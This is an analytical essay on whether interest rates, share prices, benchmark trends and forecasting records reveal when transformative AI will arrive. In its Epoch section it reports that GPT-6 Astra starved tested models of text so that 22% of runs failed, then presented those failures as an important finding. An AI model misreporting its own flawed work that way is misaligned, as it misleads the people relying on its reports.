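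### Long timelines or a trillion-dollar mistake

If investors are good at collecting and weighing information, low rates mean that transformative AI is probably decades away. If they are not, bonds are too expensive, and anyone who recognises this can bet that rates will rise.

Chow and colleagues estimated how much such a bet could be worth. For each percentage point that rates rise, a bond's price falls by a percentage roughly equal to its "duration", a measure of how many years its owner waits for payment. Privately held US government bonds were worth about $17 trillion and had an average duration of four years, so a three-point rise would reduce their value by 12%, or about $2 trillion. Bonds with over ten years left to run would account for slightly more than half of that loss, which gives a conservative estimate of $1 trillion.

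Chow and colleagues found it hard to believe that professional investors would miss such a large opportunity, so they started from the first interpretation. As an example of markets' skill, they cite the Challenger space shuttle disaster, after which investors seem to have identified the responsible company before any definitive information was public. But that judgment was about one company and one accident, and investors soon found out whether they were right. Nobody gets such quick feedback on a 30-year forecast of AI, and Chow and colleagues themselves list tests of markets' long-range forecasts as future work.

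Readers of the essay argued about a closer parallel, the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the evidence was also public. US share prices began to crash on 20 February 2020. One reader had been stocking up at home two weeks earlier and thought investors had been slow. Another replied that 21 February was the first day when at least three countries outside China each confirmed ten or more new cases, so investors may have been waiting for evidence that the virus was spreading. Even if the first reader is right, investors caught up within weeks, whereas a failure to notice transformative AI would have to last for years.

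Some people drew stronger conclusions from low rates than the argument allows. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) described a one-year real rate of 1.2% as "utterly at odds" with human-level AI within 20 years. But a one-year rate depends on what people expect over the next year. An investor certain of explosive growth in 2040 would still have no reason to demand 30% on a loan due in 2024. The relevant rate is the 30-year one, which the paper also gives.

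### Real rates in late 2026

Real rates have risen a lot since then. The 10-year rate was below −1% in early 2022 and 1.6% at the end of that year. In September 2026 it averaged 2.64%, up from 2.04% in May, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). The 30-year rate rose from −0.4% at the start of 2022 to 2.75% at the end of March 2026. By August it had reached levels last seen in the early 2000s, as econjared noted in *Two Prices, Two Problems*.

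Anyone who bet at the end of 2022 that interest rates would rise was right about the direction, but it is much less clear whether AI caused the rise.

One explanation for high real interest rates is that investors now expect faster growth. Stephen Miran, a former chair of the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, has made this case. Economist Menzie Chinn doubted it in Econbrowser's *High Real Interest Rates Because of Incipient Rapid Growth?* (2026), because earlier research suggests that growth and real rates are only weakly linked.

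AI could also be raising rates without anyone expecting an economic transformation. Companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, which competes with other demands for people's savings. The investment research firm Yardeni Research gives this explanation in Asianet Newsable's *Yardeni Says AI Buildout Is Adding To Inflation Pressure*. It also points to a smaller supply of savings as the baby boomers retire and the government runs large deficits.

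Other explanations have little to do with AI. The newsletter *econjared*'s main explanation is the extra return that investors demand for locking up their money for a long time, which it attributes to worries about government debt, uncertainty about the Federal Reserve's plans and the president's unpredictable policies. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, shows that ten-year interest rates rose between late February, just before the war with Iran began, and late September, and that most of the increase was in real rates. War and policy explain that timing at least as well as AI does.

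Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, tested two of the explanations by looking at how markets moved when news about government finances or AI came out. They found that neither kind of news explained the rise in r*, the natural short-term real interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Their method can detect a sudden response to news, but it could miss a belief that spread slowly among investors. Many estimates of r* have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Long-term rates have risen much more than that from their pandemic low, which suggests that a good part of their rise was a return to normal.

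Haver Analytics presents estimates that put the natural rate above its 2019 level in all eleven advanced economies covered, including Japan. Causes specific to the United States, such as the Federal Reserve's communication, therefore cannot explain the whole increase.

Halperin does not think the rise shows that investors now expect transformative AI. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on 31 March, he attributed it mostly to monetary policy and the fight against inflation, although he thought borrowing by AI companies was probably contributing. He pointed out that 2.75% was the highest 30-year rate in 20 or 25 years but still historically ordinary. Matthew Klein, who writes the financial newsletter *The Overshoot*, notes that real rates also rose during the productivity boom of the 1990s, from a starting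 level higher than today's.

Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates, which is what the Ramsey rule gives when σ is 1. He concedes that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected 5% growth, since many other things move rates by two or three points. He thinks expectations of 10% or 30% growth would be impossible to miss.

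The table below applies the model to the current ten-year rate of 2.64%. It shows the chance of transformative AI by September 2036 that would account for the whole difference between that rate and an assumed rate without AI. The last column assumes that AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the ten years and that growth is 30% afterward.

| Assumed ten-year rate without AI | Chance if AI always causes extinction | Chance if AI always causes 30% growth |
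|---|---|---|
| 2.8% (the model's own figure) | 0% | 0% |
| 1.6% (end of 2022) | 10% | 15% |
| 0.4% (an earlier average that Yardeni uses for comparison) | 20% | 32% |
| −1.0% (early 2022) | 30% | 48% |

The bottom row is a poor guide because early 2022 was unusual, and Halperin is surely right that inflation and monetary policy caused much of the later rise. But it is difficult to choose between the first two rows, and the choice determines whether the implied probability that investors give transformative AI is zero or about one in seven. Even the bottom row is incompatible with near-certainty. If the model is right, the argument still works against the most confident short timelines, but it cannot show whether the probability is small or moderate.

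### Why share prices are harder to read

Investors who expect AI to transform the economy would probably buy shares in AI companies, and those shares have risen a great deal. But Halperin considers share prices a worse signal than interest rates.

One reason to look at interest rates rather than share prices is that rates would rise whether investors came to expect extinction or rapid growth, while share prices could move in either direction. Extinction would make shares worthless, so a growing fear of it should lower their prices, but rapid growth may raise them. If investors came to see both as more likely, the net effect on share prices would be unclear.

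Even rapid growth does not necessarily raise share prices. A share is worth the sum of its future dividends, discounted at the interest rate. If dividends grow at the same steady rate g as the economy and we ignore risk, the price of a share is

price = dividend / (r − g)

Substituting r = ρ + σg gives

price = dividend / (ρ + (σ − 1)g)

If σ is 1, growth doesn't affect the price, because the higher interest rate exactly cancels the higher future dividends. With ρ at 1%, the price is 100 times the dividend whether the economy grows by 2% or 30%. If σ is 2, the price falls from 33 times the dividend at 2% growth to about 3 times at 30%. Faster growth raises the price only if σ is less than 1, and economists disagree about its value.

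The formula describes the average company, and an AI developer's profits might grow much faster than the economy. But a technology could also transform the economy without making its developers very rich. Roytburg reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026) that Halperin compared OpenAI and Anthropic to the taxi apps Uber and Lyft, whose competition has kept them less profitable than Google or Apple. When Halperin said this, in September 2026, both AI companies were still private, so ordinary investors could not buy their shares on the stock market.

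If people buy AI shares as insurance, high prices could reflect fear of AI's effects as much as confidence in AI companies' profits. A worker who fears losing their job to AI may want shares that would do well if that happened, even at a price that makes the average return poor. Andrew Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) considers this kind of motive.

### Would informed traders move interest rates?

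The interest-rate argument assumes that informed traders seeking profit will push rates to the right level. Some critics doubt that this can work for transformative AI, even if the rest of the model is correct.

A contract that pays $100 on the day after transformative AI arrives would be worth nothing to its owner on that day, who would be either dead or so rich that $100 made no difference. An earlier owner could profit only by selling it to someone who had not realised this. If everyone realised it, nobody would pay anything for the contract, however likely transformative AI was.

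A bet on rising interest rates could pay off years before transformative AI arrives. According to the model, though, rates rise when people save less, and one rich investor who expects it soon cannot spend enough to affect the world's supply of savings. That would take something like tens of millions of people saving less. On this view, interest rates mainly reflect what ordinary, fairly well-off savers believe, and the best-informed traders have no reason to correct the rates if those savers are wrong.

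Chow and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They pointed out that someone who believes in short timelines can borrow for 30 years at today's low rate and spend the money now, for example on AI safety research. The loan is a good deal even if the market never corrects itself. This answers the claim that there is no way to gain, but it does not show that rates would move much, because people can borrow only as much as lenders allow and most want to spend only a limited amount at once.

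A commenter on the original essay also raised a practical obstacle, writing that nobody at the trading firm Jane Street would use the firm's money for a bet on interest rates that might take years to pay off. Another doubted that traders considered the probability of transformative AI at all when they priced bonds, in which case low rates would not show that they thought it unlikely. Others replied that traders had every incentive to think about it, since AI was already in the news and arguments about its future were public.

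Shulman disagreed with the claim that short timelines offer no profitable bets. Each advance raises expectations of future AI sales, and therefore the value of AI companies, so an early investor can sell at a profit before transformative AI arrives, while money still matters. This can happen even if AI eventually kills or dispossesses every investor, as long as enough people believe beforehand that ownership will keep its value.

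He also questioned whether money would become worthless. A group of governments trying to build advanced AI would need chips and skilled workers, and could get more of both by credibly promising to reward chip owners and workers afterwards. Money would also still be useful to someone who hoped to spend it on charity.

Shulman's reply refutes the strong form of the objection, but he agreed that interest rates were a poor and lagging indicator. The investors he knew who expected transformative AI soon were mostly buying AI shares, because they expected higher returns from them than from betting on rates. Some also liked cheap 30-year mortgages, which apply the borrowing strategy on a small scale. The best-informed investors may therefore be putting their money into the assets whose prices are hardest to interpret.

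His point about property raises another problem for the interest-rate argument. People have a reason to save for the transition if money will still be valuable afterward. If money will be worthless, they have a reason to spend now, but traders have less to gain from pushing rates up. The argument is strongest between these extremes, when many people expect to be much richer and traders still have some years to profit from the change.

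### How growth could leave rates low

Other critics accept that investors may have thought carefully about AI, but deny that expecting rapid growth would lead to high interest rates.

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model in which people benefit from AI very unequally. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports that when AI can do most human work in the model, annual growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return on shares over safe assets, rises from 6% to more than 20%.

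Andrews and Farboodi explain how this can happen. AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, such as shares. The people whose choices determine the price of safe bonds own few such assets, and their wages may fall, so their consumption can shrink while the economy booms. The g in the Ramsey rule is then the growth in these bond buyers' consumption. If they expect it to fall by 1% a year, and ρ is 1% and σ is 1 as before, then even if everyone else is getting richer quickly, the real rate is 1% − 1% = 0.

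Chow and colleagues had considered inequality in 2023 and thought it would weaken the effect without reversing it. They argued that rich people have more influence on asset prices, so the winners' desire to spend early would dominate. This assumes that the winners will borrow heavily against their expected gains, which they may not be able to do if those gains are very uncertain or if lenders will not accept them as security. Chow and colleagues also doubted that the whole economy could grow by 30% without almost everyone benefiting. That point has some force, although Maresca's growth rate is 11%, which is transformative by most standards but well short of 30%.

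*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, though its result also depends on its assumptions. In its model, the richer a household is when transformative AI arrives, the more AI labour it controls afterwards. Households therefore compete to build wealth, which pushes one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. We cannot tell from these two models which way rates would go, and a low rate is hard to interpret until economists have some way to choose between them.

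Uncertainty can have a similar effect even without inequality. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calibrated a model to technology companies' spending on AI and the value of the stock market. In the model, expected long-term growth was about 7% a year, but with a lot of risk, and the safe interest rate rose by only about half a percentage point. Halperin's rule of thumb would give a rise of four or five points. The model's rise is smaller because safe bonds are most valuable if the boom fails, and people will pay more for that protection when the risk is greater.

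Several other mechanisms could keep rates low:

- People who own AI companies may save most of their gains. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, describes how AI could move income to such owners and lower interest rates over time.
- Growth may bring new products instead of more of the old ones. Money is still useful to someone who is already rich if it will soon buy, for example, a longer life. Andrews and Farboodi report that Chow and colleagues discuss models of this kind in an appendix to their 2026 version.
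- People may be short-sighted, and continue to save as usual whatever they expect.

Andrews and Farboodi find that long-term yields have fallen around major AI model releases, which is hard to reconcile with the simple argument that expecting transformative AI should raise rates. In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, the large bond investor PIMCO cites such falls as a sign that investors are lowering their estimates of the natural rate. At least one major bond investor is therefore thinking about AI and does not assume that progress should raise rates.

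### Which premises survive

People plausibly save less if they expect to be much richer or dead, and there is some evidence for this. This premise is strongest for extinction, because Maresca's distinction between winners and losers does not apply if everybody dies. But traders also have the least to gain from correctly predicting extinction, so rates would rise only if a very large number of savers changed their behaviour.

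For growth, the argument also depends on buyers of safe bonds expecting to share in the gains, which is its weakest part. A buyer who expects AI to make the economy grow by 11% a year but also to take their job has good reason to accept a low interest rate.

The premise that AI's effect on rates would overwhelm all other influences holds only for extreme forecasts. If most savers were confident that AI would bring 30% growth to everyone within ten years, a ten-year real rate of 2.64% would be almost impossible to explain, so that rate is good evidence that most savers do not believe this. Whether they are right to doubt it depends on whether they have examined the evidence, and Shulman's conversations with investors suggest that in 2023 many had not examined it closely.

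## The view that caution about capability trends is justified

Someone who had examined the evidence closely could still have had good reasons to discount it. They might doubt that AI systems will keep improving at the measured rate. Or they might accept the trend but doubt that better test scores will lead to useful work, that useful work will make AI companies profitable, or that the profits will justify current share prices. A new benchmark record is evidence against the first doubt, but it may be only weak evidence against the others.

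### From test scores to useful work

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products that use them, and adopting those products. They expect adoption in areas where mistakes are dangerous to lag decades behind capability, because organisations and regulations change slowly. Factories likewise gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took decades. The essay counts electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the label doesn't imply that AI's effects will be small.

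On this view, benchmarks mostly track invention. In slides for a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan wrote that evaluating a model does not show whether products built on it are useful.

Even tests designed to measure economic value can give very different impressions. In February, Brand and Burnham (2026) compared three of them in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* The best models matched or beat professionals on 74% of the tasks in OpenAI's GDPval, which are mostly research and writing. They passed 30% of the tasks in APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law, and only 4% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

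*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for paying clients. The projects include animations, floor plans and product designs, and took people 29 hours on average. Three human judges compare each AI submission with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Failed submissions included corrupt files and an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes.

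| Results published | Best agent | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2. The best agent therefore went from completing about 6 of the 240 projects to about 99 in just over a year. Anyone who took the 2.5% to mean AI was years away from such work was badly wrong. Even someone who extended the October-to-July trend in log-odds would have predicted only about 31% for November.

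Some of the rise came from better test conditions. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their work. But the models mattered too. Under the July conditions, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Fable 5 scored 15.8%, although Fable 5 had a larger budget.

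A cautious reader can point out that the best agent still fails on most projects, and that the projects are unusually easy to delegate. Each comes with a complete brief, and the index leaves out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham therefore think that even very high scores would show that workers could delegate many more tasks, but not that AI could do their whole jobs. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer. METR's time horizon is therefore a poor guide to this kind of work, because it assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI.

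Epoch AI tested models on its own work, which is closer to a normal job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models in the October round on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of Epoch's requirements for employees. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

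In November, Hong found that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models scored about the same on Epoch's capability index. A forecaster who relied on the index would have missed this 17-point difference in performance at work. But if the November round is comparable with the earlier one, the best score also rose by 17 points in about a month.

Hong and colleagues stress that 65% is still a failed task, because a manager would reject the work or send it back. This may explain why capability can rise for a long time with little economic effect. Suppose a person charges H for a project, and an AI agent succeeds with probability p. If running the agent costs a, checking its work costs c and a failed attempt is useless, trying the agent first saves money when

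p × H > a + c

The average project in the Remote Labor Index cost $633. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If checking the work costs another $100, using the agent saves a client money only if it succeeds more than 39% of the time. The rise in the success rate from 2.5% to 15.8% would have saved the client nothing, while the rise to 41.3% would have made the agent barely worth using. Economic value can therefore lag behind test scores and then catch up quickly. Epoch has already begun to automate one simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try.

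The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), which uses data from inside OpenAI, says that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Staff may have given the agents harder tasks as they improved, which would hide some of the progress.

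Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in practice. METR's estimates for the best models had reached about 16 hours by May, several times the length of the tasks on which OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time. If the gap were a constant factor of five and time horizons doubled every six months, AI's performance on real work would trail the chart by about 14 months. That delay matters much less for a forecast of the next decade than for one of next year. Naam thinks the gap is widening, which would make the delay grow, but he has only a few months of data to support this so far.

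Among 101 OpenAI research staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's members for three months to keep access to the best coding agents. This strongly suggests that the test scores reflect at least some usefulness at work, though AI researchers are unusually quick to adopt AI and unusually good at using it.

### Acemoglu's estimate of the effect on growth

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), estimated in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Total factor productivity is the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. His method uses a result called Hulten's theorem, which in this case gives

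productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

He built the two terms from other researchers' estimates:

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI could help with or perform | 19.9% |
| Share of those that firms could profitably automate within ten years | 23% |
| Share of all tasks affected (19.9% × 23%) | 4.6% |
| Saving in labour costs on an affected task | 27% |
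| Labour's share of the task's total cost | 53.5% |
| Total cost saving on an affected task (27% × 53.5%) | 14.4% |
| Productivity gain (4.6% × 14.4%) | 0.66% |

The 27% saving came from experiments on tasks that are easy for AI to learn, such as writing short documents and answering customers' questions. Acemoglu expected smaller savings on harder tasks and lowered his estimate to 0.53%. Gross domestic product (GDP) would rise by more, because firms would also invest more. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts his estimate of the GDP increase at 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade. Walsh notes in *A new look at the economics of AI* that Goldman Sachs had predicted a 7% increase for the world.

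The inputs now look too low. They describe roughly what AI could do in 2023, and the 23% came from a study of computer vision, not the language models behind the recent progress. Holding capability near its starting level in a ten-year forecast amounts to assuming that the trend will stop. If firms could profitably automate every task in the 19.9%, the gain would be 2.9%.

But the formula also provides a strong argument for caution. If AI affected half of all tasks and cut their labour costs by 80%, the gain would be 0.5 × 0.8 × 53.5%, or about 21%. This is a rough figure, because the formula is accurate only for small changes. Spread over ten years, the gain would add about two percentage points to annual growth, which would be extraordinary but far below the 30% growth in the interest-rate argument. Making existing work cheaper is therefore unlikely to produce explosive growth within a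 decade. That would need something the calculation leaves out, such as AI that greatly speeds up invention.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* examines the four ways AI can raise productivity in Acemoglu's framework, and why his forecast is so much lower than other economists'. Much of the disagreement is about the effects he did not count. He mentioned that AI might transform science but did not expect this within ten years. The evidence from AI research is mixed. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. OpenAI's researchers credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, although one said an agent had suggested important ones.

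*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from the claim that AI's effects will arrive gradually to the conclusion that AI resembles past technologies. Slow growth at first would not settle whether AI is normal or transformative, because the early years of either kind of technology could look much the same in economic statistics.

### Confident predictions that failed

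People have been wrong about AI before, sometimes when their predictions were based on real technical progress. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Those ten years have now passed. The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, according to Deena Mousa in *Works in Progress*. She cited a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. Radiologists also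 talk to patients and other doctors, supervise scans and teach. If AI makes scans faster and cheaper to read, doctors may also order more of them.

Hinton was right that AI would become good at reading many kinds of image, but he wrongly inferred what would happen to a profession from AI's performance on one part of its work. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against this mistake, and someone could make it again when interpreting the Remote Labor Index.

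Predictions about driverless cars were wrong mainly about timing. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis by the following year. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxi service in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it. But Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a fully driverless service to the public in part of Arizona in 2020, and by spring 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several cities.

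Investors were right to doubt the early forecasts for driverless taxis, even though the taxis eventually worked. At a discount rate of 10% a year, profits that arrive ten years late are worth only 39% as much as profits that arrive on time, so investors can lose a lot of money on a technology that succeeds late.

The comparison fits most office work less well. A driverless car has to handle rare and dangerous situations without anyone checking its decisions first, whereas a person can read an AI-written report before using it. Companies can therefore sell AI for office work while it is still unreliable. The long delay is more relevant to medicine and other fields where errors are serious and hard to catch.

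Two famous failures are also too few to establish a track record, and a critic could counter them with the repeated claims that AI had hit a wall.

### People with an interest in the trend

Many people who publicise AI progress profit from it. For example, Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and its benchmark results in the month of its planned stock market debut, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* said they gave the company the momentum it would have hoped for.

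A company can give a misleading impression without publishing anything false, by choosing which tests to emphasise. OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5% of the cost per task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) adds that the comparison used partial-credit scores and covered all 122 tasks for Astra but only 113 for Fable.

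This is a good reason to be careful when comparing rival products, but a much weaker reason to doubt the overall trend, because organisations that sell no models have measured it too. The Center for AI Safety found a sixfold rise on the Remote Labor Index before Anthropic published its higher figure. The Center campaigns about the dangers of AI, so it has its own reasons to draw attention to rapid progress. But its researchers had fixed the projects before the newer models existed, so nobody could choose the test after seeing the scores.

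Companies sometimes publish unflattering results as well. OpenAI's data shows its agents failing on more than half of short research tasks, and Anthropic's results put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ahead of Fable 5.2 on a test of business workflows. Sceptics have interests too. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, were turning their essay into a book.

### Progress without profits

AI could become as useful as its developers hope and still be a poor investment. Suppose an AI agent saves a company $100 on a task and costs its developer $5 to run. A developer without rivals could charge almost $100. If several developers offer equally good agents, competition should push the price towards $5, leaving the company with nearly all of the benefit.

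Prices in November 2026 suggest that competition is strong. Developers charge by the token, a small unit of text. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, down from $50 for Fable 5.1. OpenAI cut its price for Astra by 20%, also to $40. Google charges $15 for Gemini 4 Neon, and Alibaba charges $4.50 for Qwen4-Max.

The leading developers can still charge almost nine times as much as Alibaba, so some customers must think the best models are worth the extra money. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, expect the value of AI to be concentrated in a few fields such as chip design and finance, and say Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many other tasks. Lower prices do not necessarily mean lower profits, since the cost of running a model may fall even faster. AI companies'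 rapid revenue growth shows strong demand, but not how much money will be left after they pay for chips, electricity and the next model.

Competition is a reason to doubt AI shares, but it does not explain low interest rates. If customers receive most of the gains from AI, ordinary people's consumption should grow faster, which raises interest rates under the Ramsey rule. Someone who expects AI to be transformative but unprofitable therefore has reason to avoid AI shares and to bet against long-term bonds.

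Central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have mostly warned about prices and debt, and have not claimed that AI progress is about to stop:

- **Bank of England, October 2025.** Its Financial Policy Committee said that the risk of a sharp fall in markets had increased and that the shares of AI-focused technology companies looked especially expensive.
- **IMF, October 2025.** Managing director Kristalina Georgieva said that share valuations were heading towards levels last seen during the internet boom 25 years earlier.
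- **European Central Bank, November 2025.** Its financial stability review warned that high valuations and the market's dependence on a few large technology companies left it exposed to sudden falls.
- **Bank of England, December 2025.** It added a warning about the growing use of debt to build AI infrastructure, which could spread losses to lenders if AI companies disappointed.
- **IMF, January 2026.** It estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter financial conditions, could reduce global growth by about 0.4 percentage points that year.

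In its October warning, the Bank of England listed technical breakthroughs among the dangers. An advance that made it possible to build powerful AI with far fewer chips could reduce the value of companies that have spent heavily on data centres.

These warnings are hard to test because they included no date or correct price. AI shares fell sharply at times in 2026, but that does not prove they had been overpriced, since shares can also fall when interest rates change or when investors sell to repay debts. The internet boom shows how long the test can take. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, asked in December 1996 whether "irrational exuberance" had inflated share prices. The Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares stood at about 1,300. It reached 5,000 in March 2000 and fell to about 1,100 in October 2002. Internet use grew throughout, but many people who had forecast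 that growth still lost money.

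## Have forecasters underestimated AI progress?

Most groups of forecasters who answered fixed questions before anyone knew the results expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and they were furthest off on mathematics. People who already followed AI closely did better, though some of them overestimated progress. These group forecasts are a fairer test than Hinton's prediction about radiologists, which people remember because it failed, or Aschenbrenner's essay, which people remember partly because so much of it came true.

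### Forecasts of benchmark scores in 2021 and 2022

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a forecasting contest with the prediction company Hypermind. One question concerned MATH, a benchmark of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The median forecast was 12.7% for June 2022 and about 52% for June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 forecast was so high. At the end of June 2022, less than a year after the forecasts were made, Google published a model called Minerva that scored 50.3%, almost reaching the forecast for 2025.

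The size of this miss depends heavily on the deadline. Before Minerva, the best published score was 6.9%, so if the first year had ended a week earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, also rose faster than the contest's forecasters expected. But researchers made slower progress than expected on making image classifiers robust to deliberately altered pictures.

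In the larger Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people selected for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). They could revise their forecasts until 31 October, four months after Minerva appeared.

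By mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
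| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results were not independent, because a better language model raises all four scores together. If they had been, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. Even with perfect correlation, the chance of all four happening could not exceed that of the least likely one, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%.

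The same participants overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. In both fields, the experts were more optimistic about technology than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts' better record may therefore reflect general optimism about their field as much as a better understanding of it.

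Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual participants did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The Forecasting Research Institute says this was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities, or unlikely events that did not happen. So the result does not show that extending trends would have predicted the AI scores.

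### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the first survey, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay.

In 2023, the essayist Scott Alexander judged the researchers' forecasts "just right" in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his count, six milestones had arrived earlier than the median forecast and six later. The researchers had correctly forecast 2023 for the history essay.

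But a milestone that the researchers expected in 2066 could affect Alexander's count only if it had already happened. One such milestone was proving theorems that the top mathematics journals would publish. In May 2026, AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A mathematician wrote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that they would have recommended the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation if a human had written it. By that judgment, AI reached the milestone 40 years earlier than the researchers forecast in 2016.

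The 2022 survey asked the same questions as the earlier one, but its forecasts were much less accurate. By the time Alexander graded them, nine milestones had arrived earlier than the median forecast and none later. Eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90% confidence intervals. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey closed and met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

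Some of the nine milestones had been met before the survey began. In 2019 an AI program beat leading professional poker players, yet the median respondent in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027. Many researchers may not have known about this public result, and others may have assumed that a survey about the future would not ask about something that had already happened. That assumption does not explain the forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT met, because those were still in the future at the time of the survey.

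Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a delay that sounded reasonable, without working out a date. In both surveys, respondents put moderately hard tasks about five to ten years away. The typical forecast date was three years later in the 2022 survey than in the 2016 survey, despite rapid AI progress between the two.

The most widely quoted question asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the years by which the median researcher thought this at least 50% likely:

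| Survey | Median year | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

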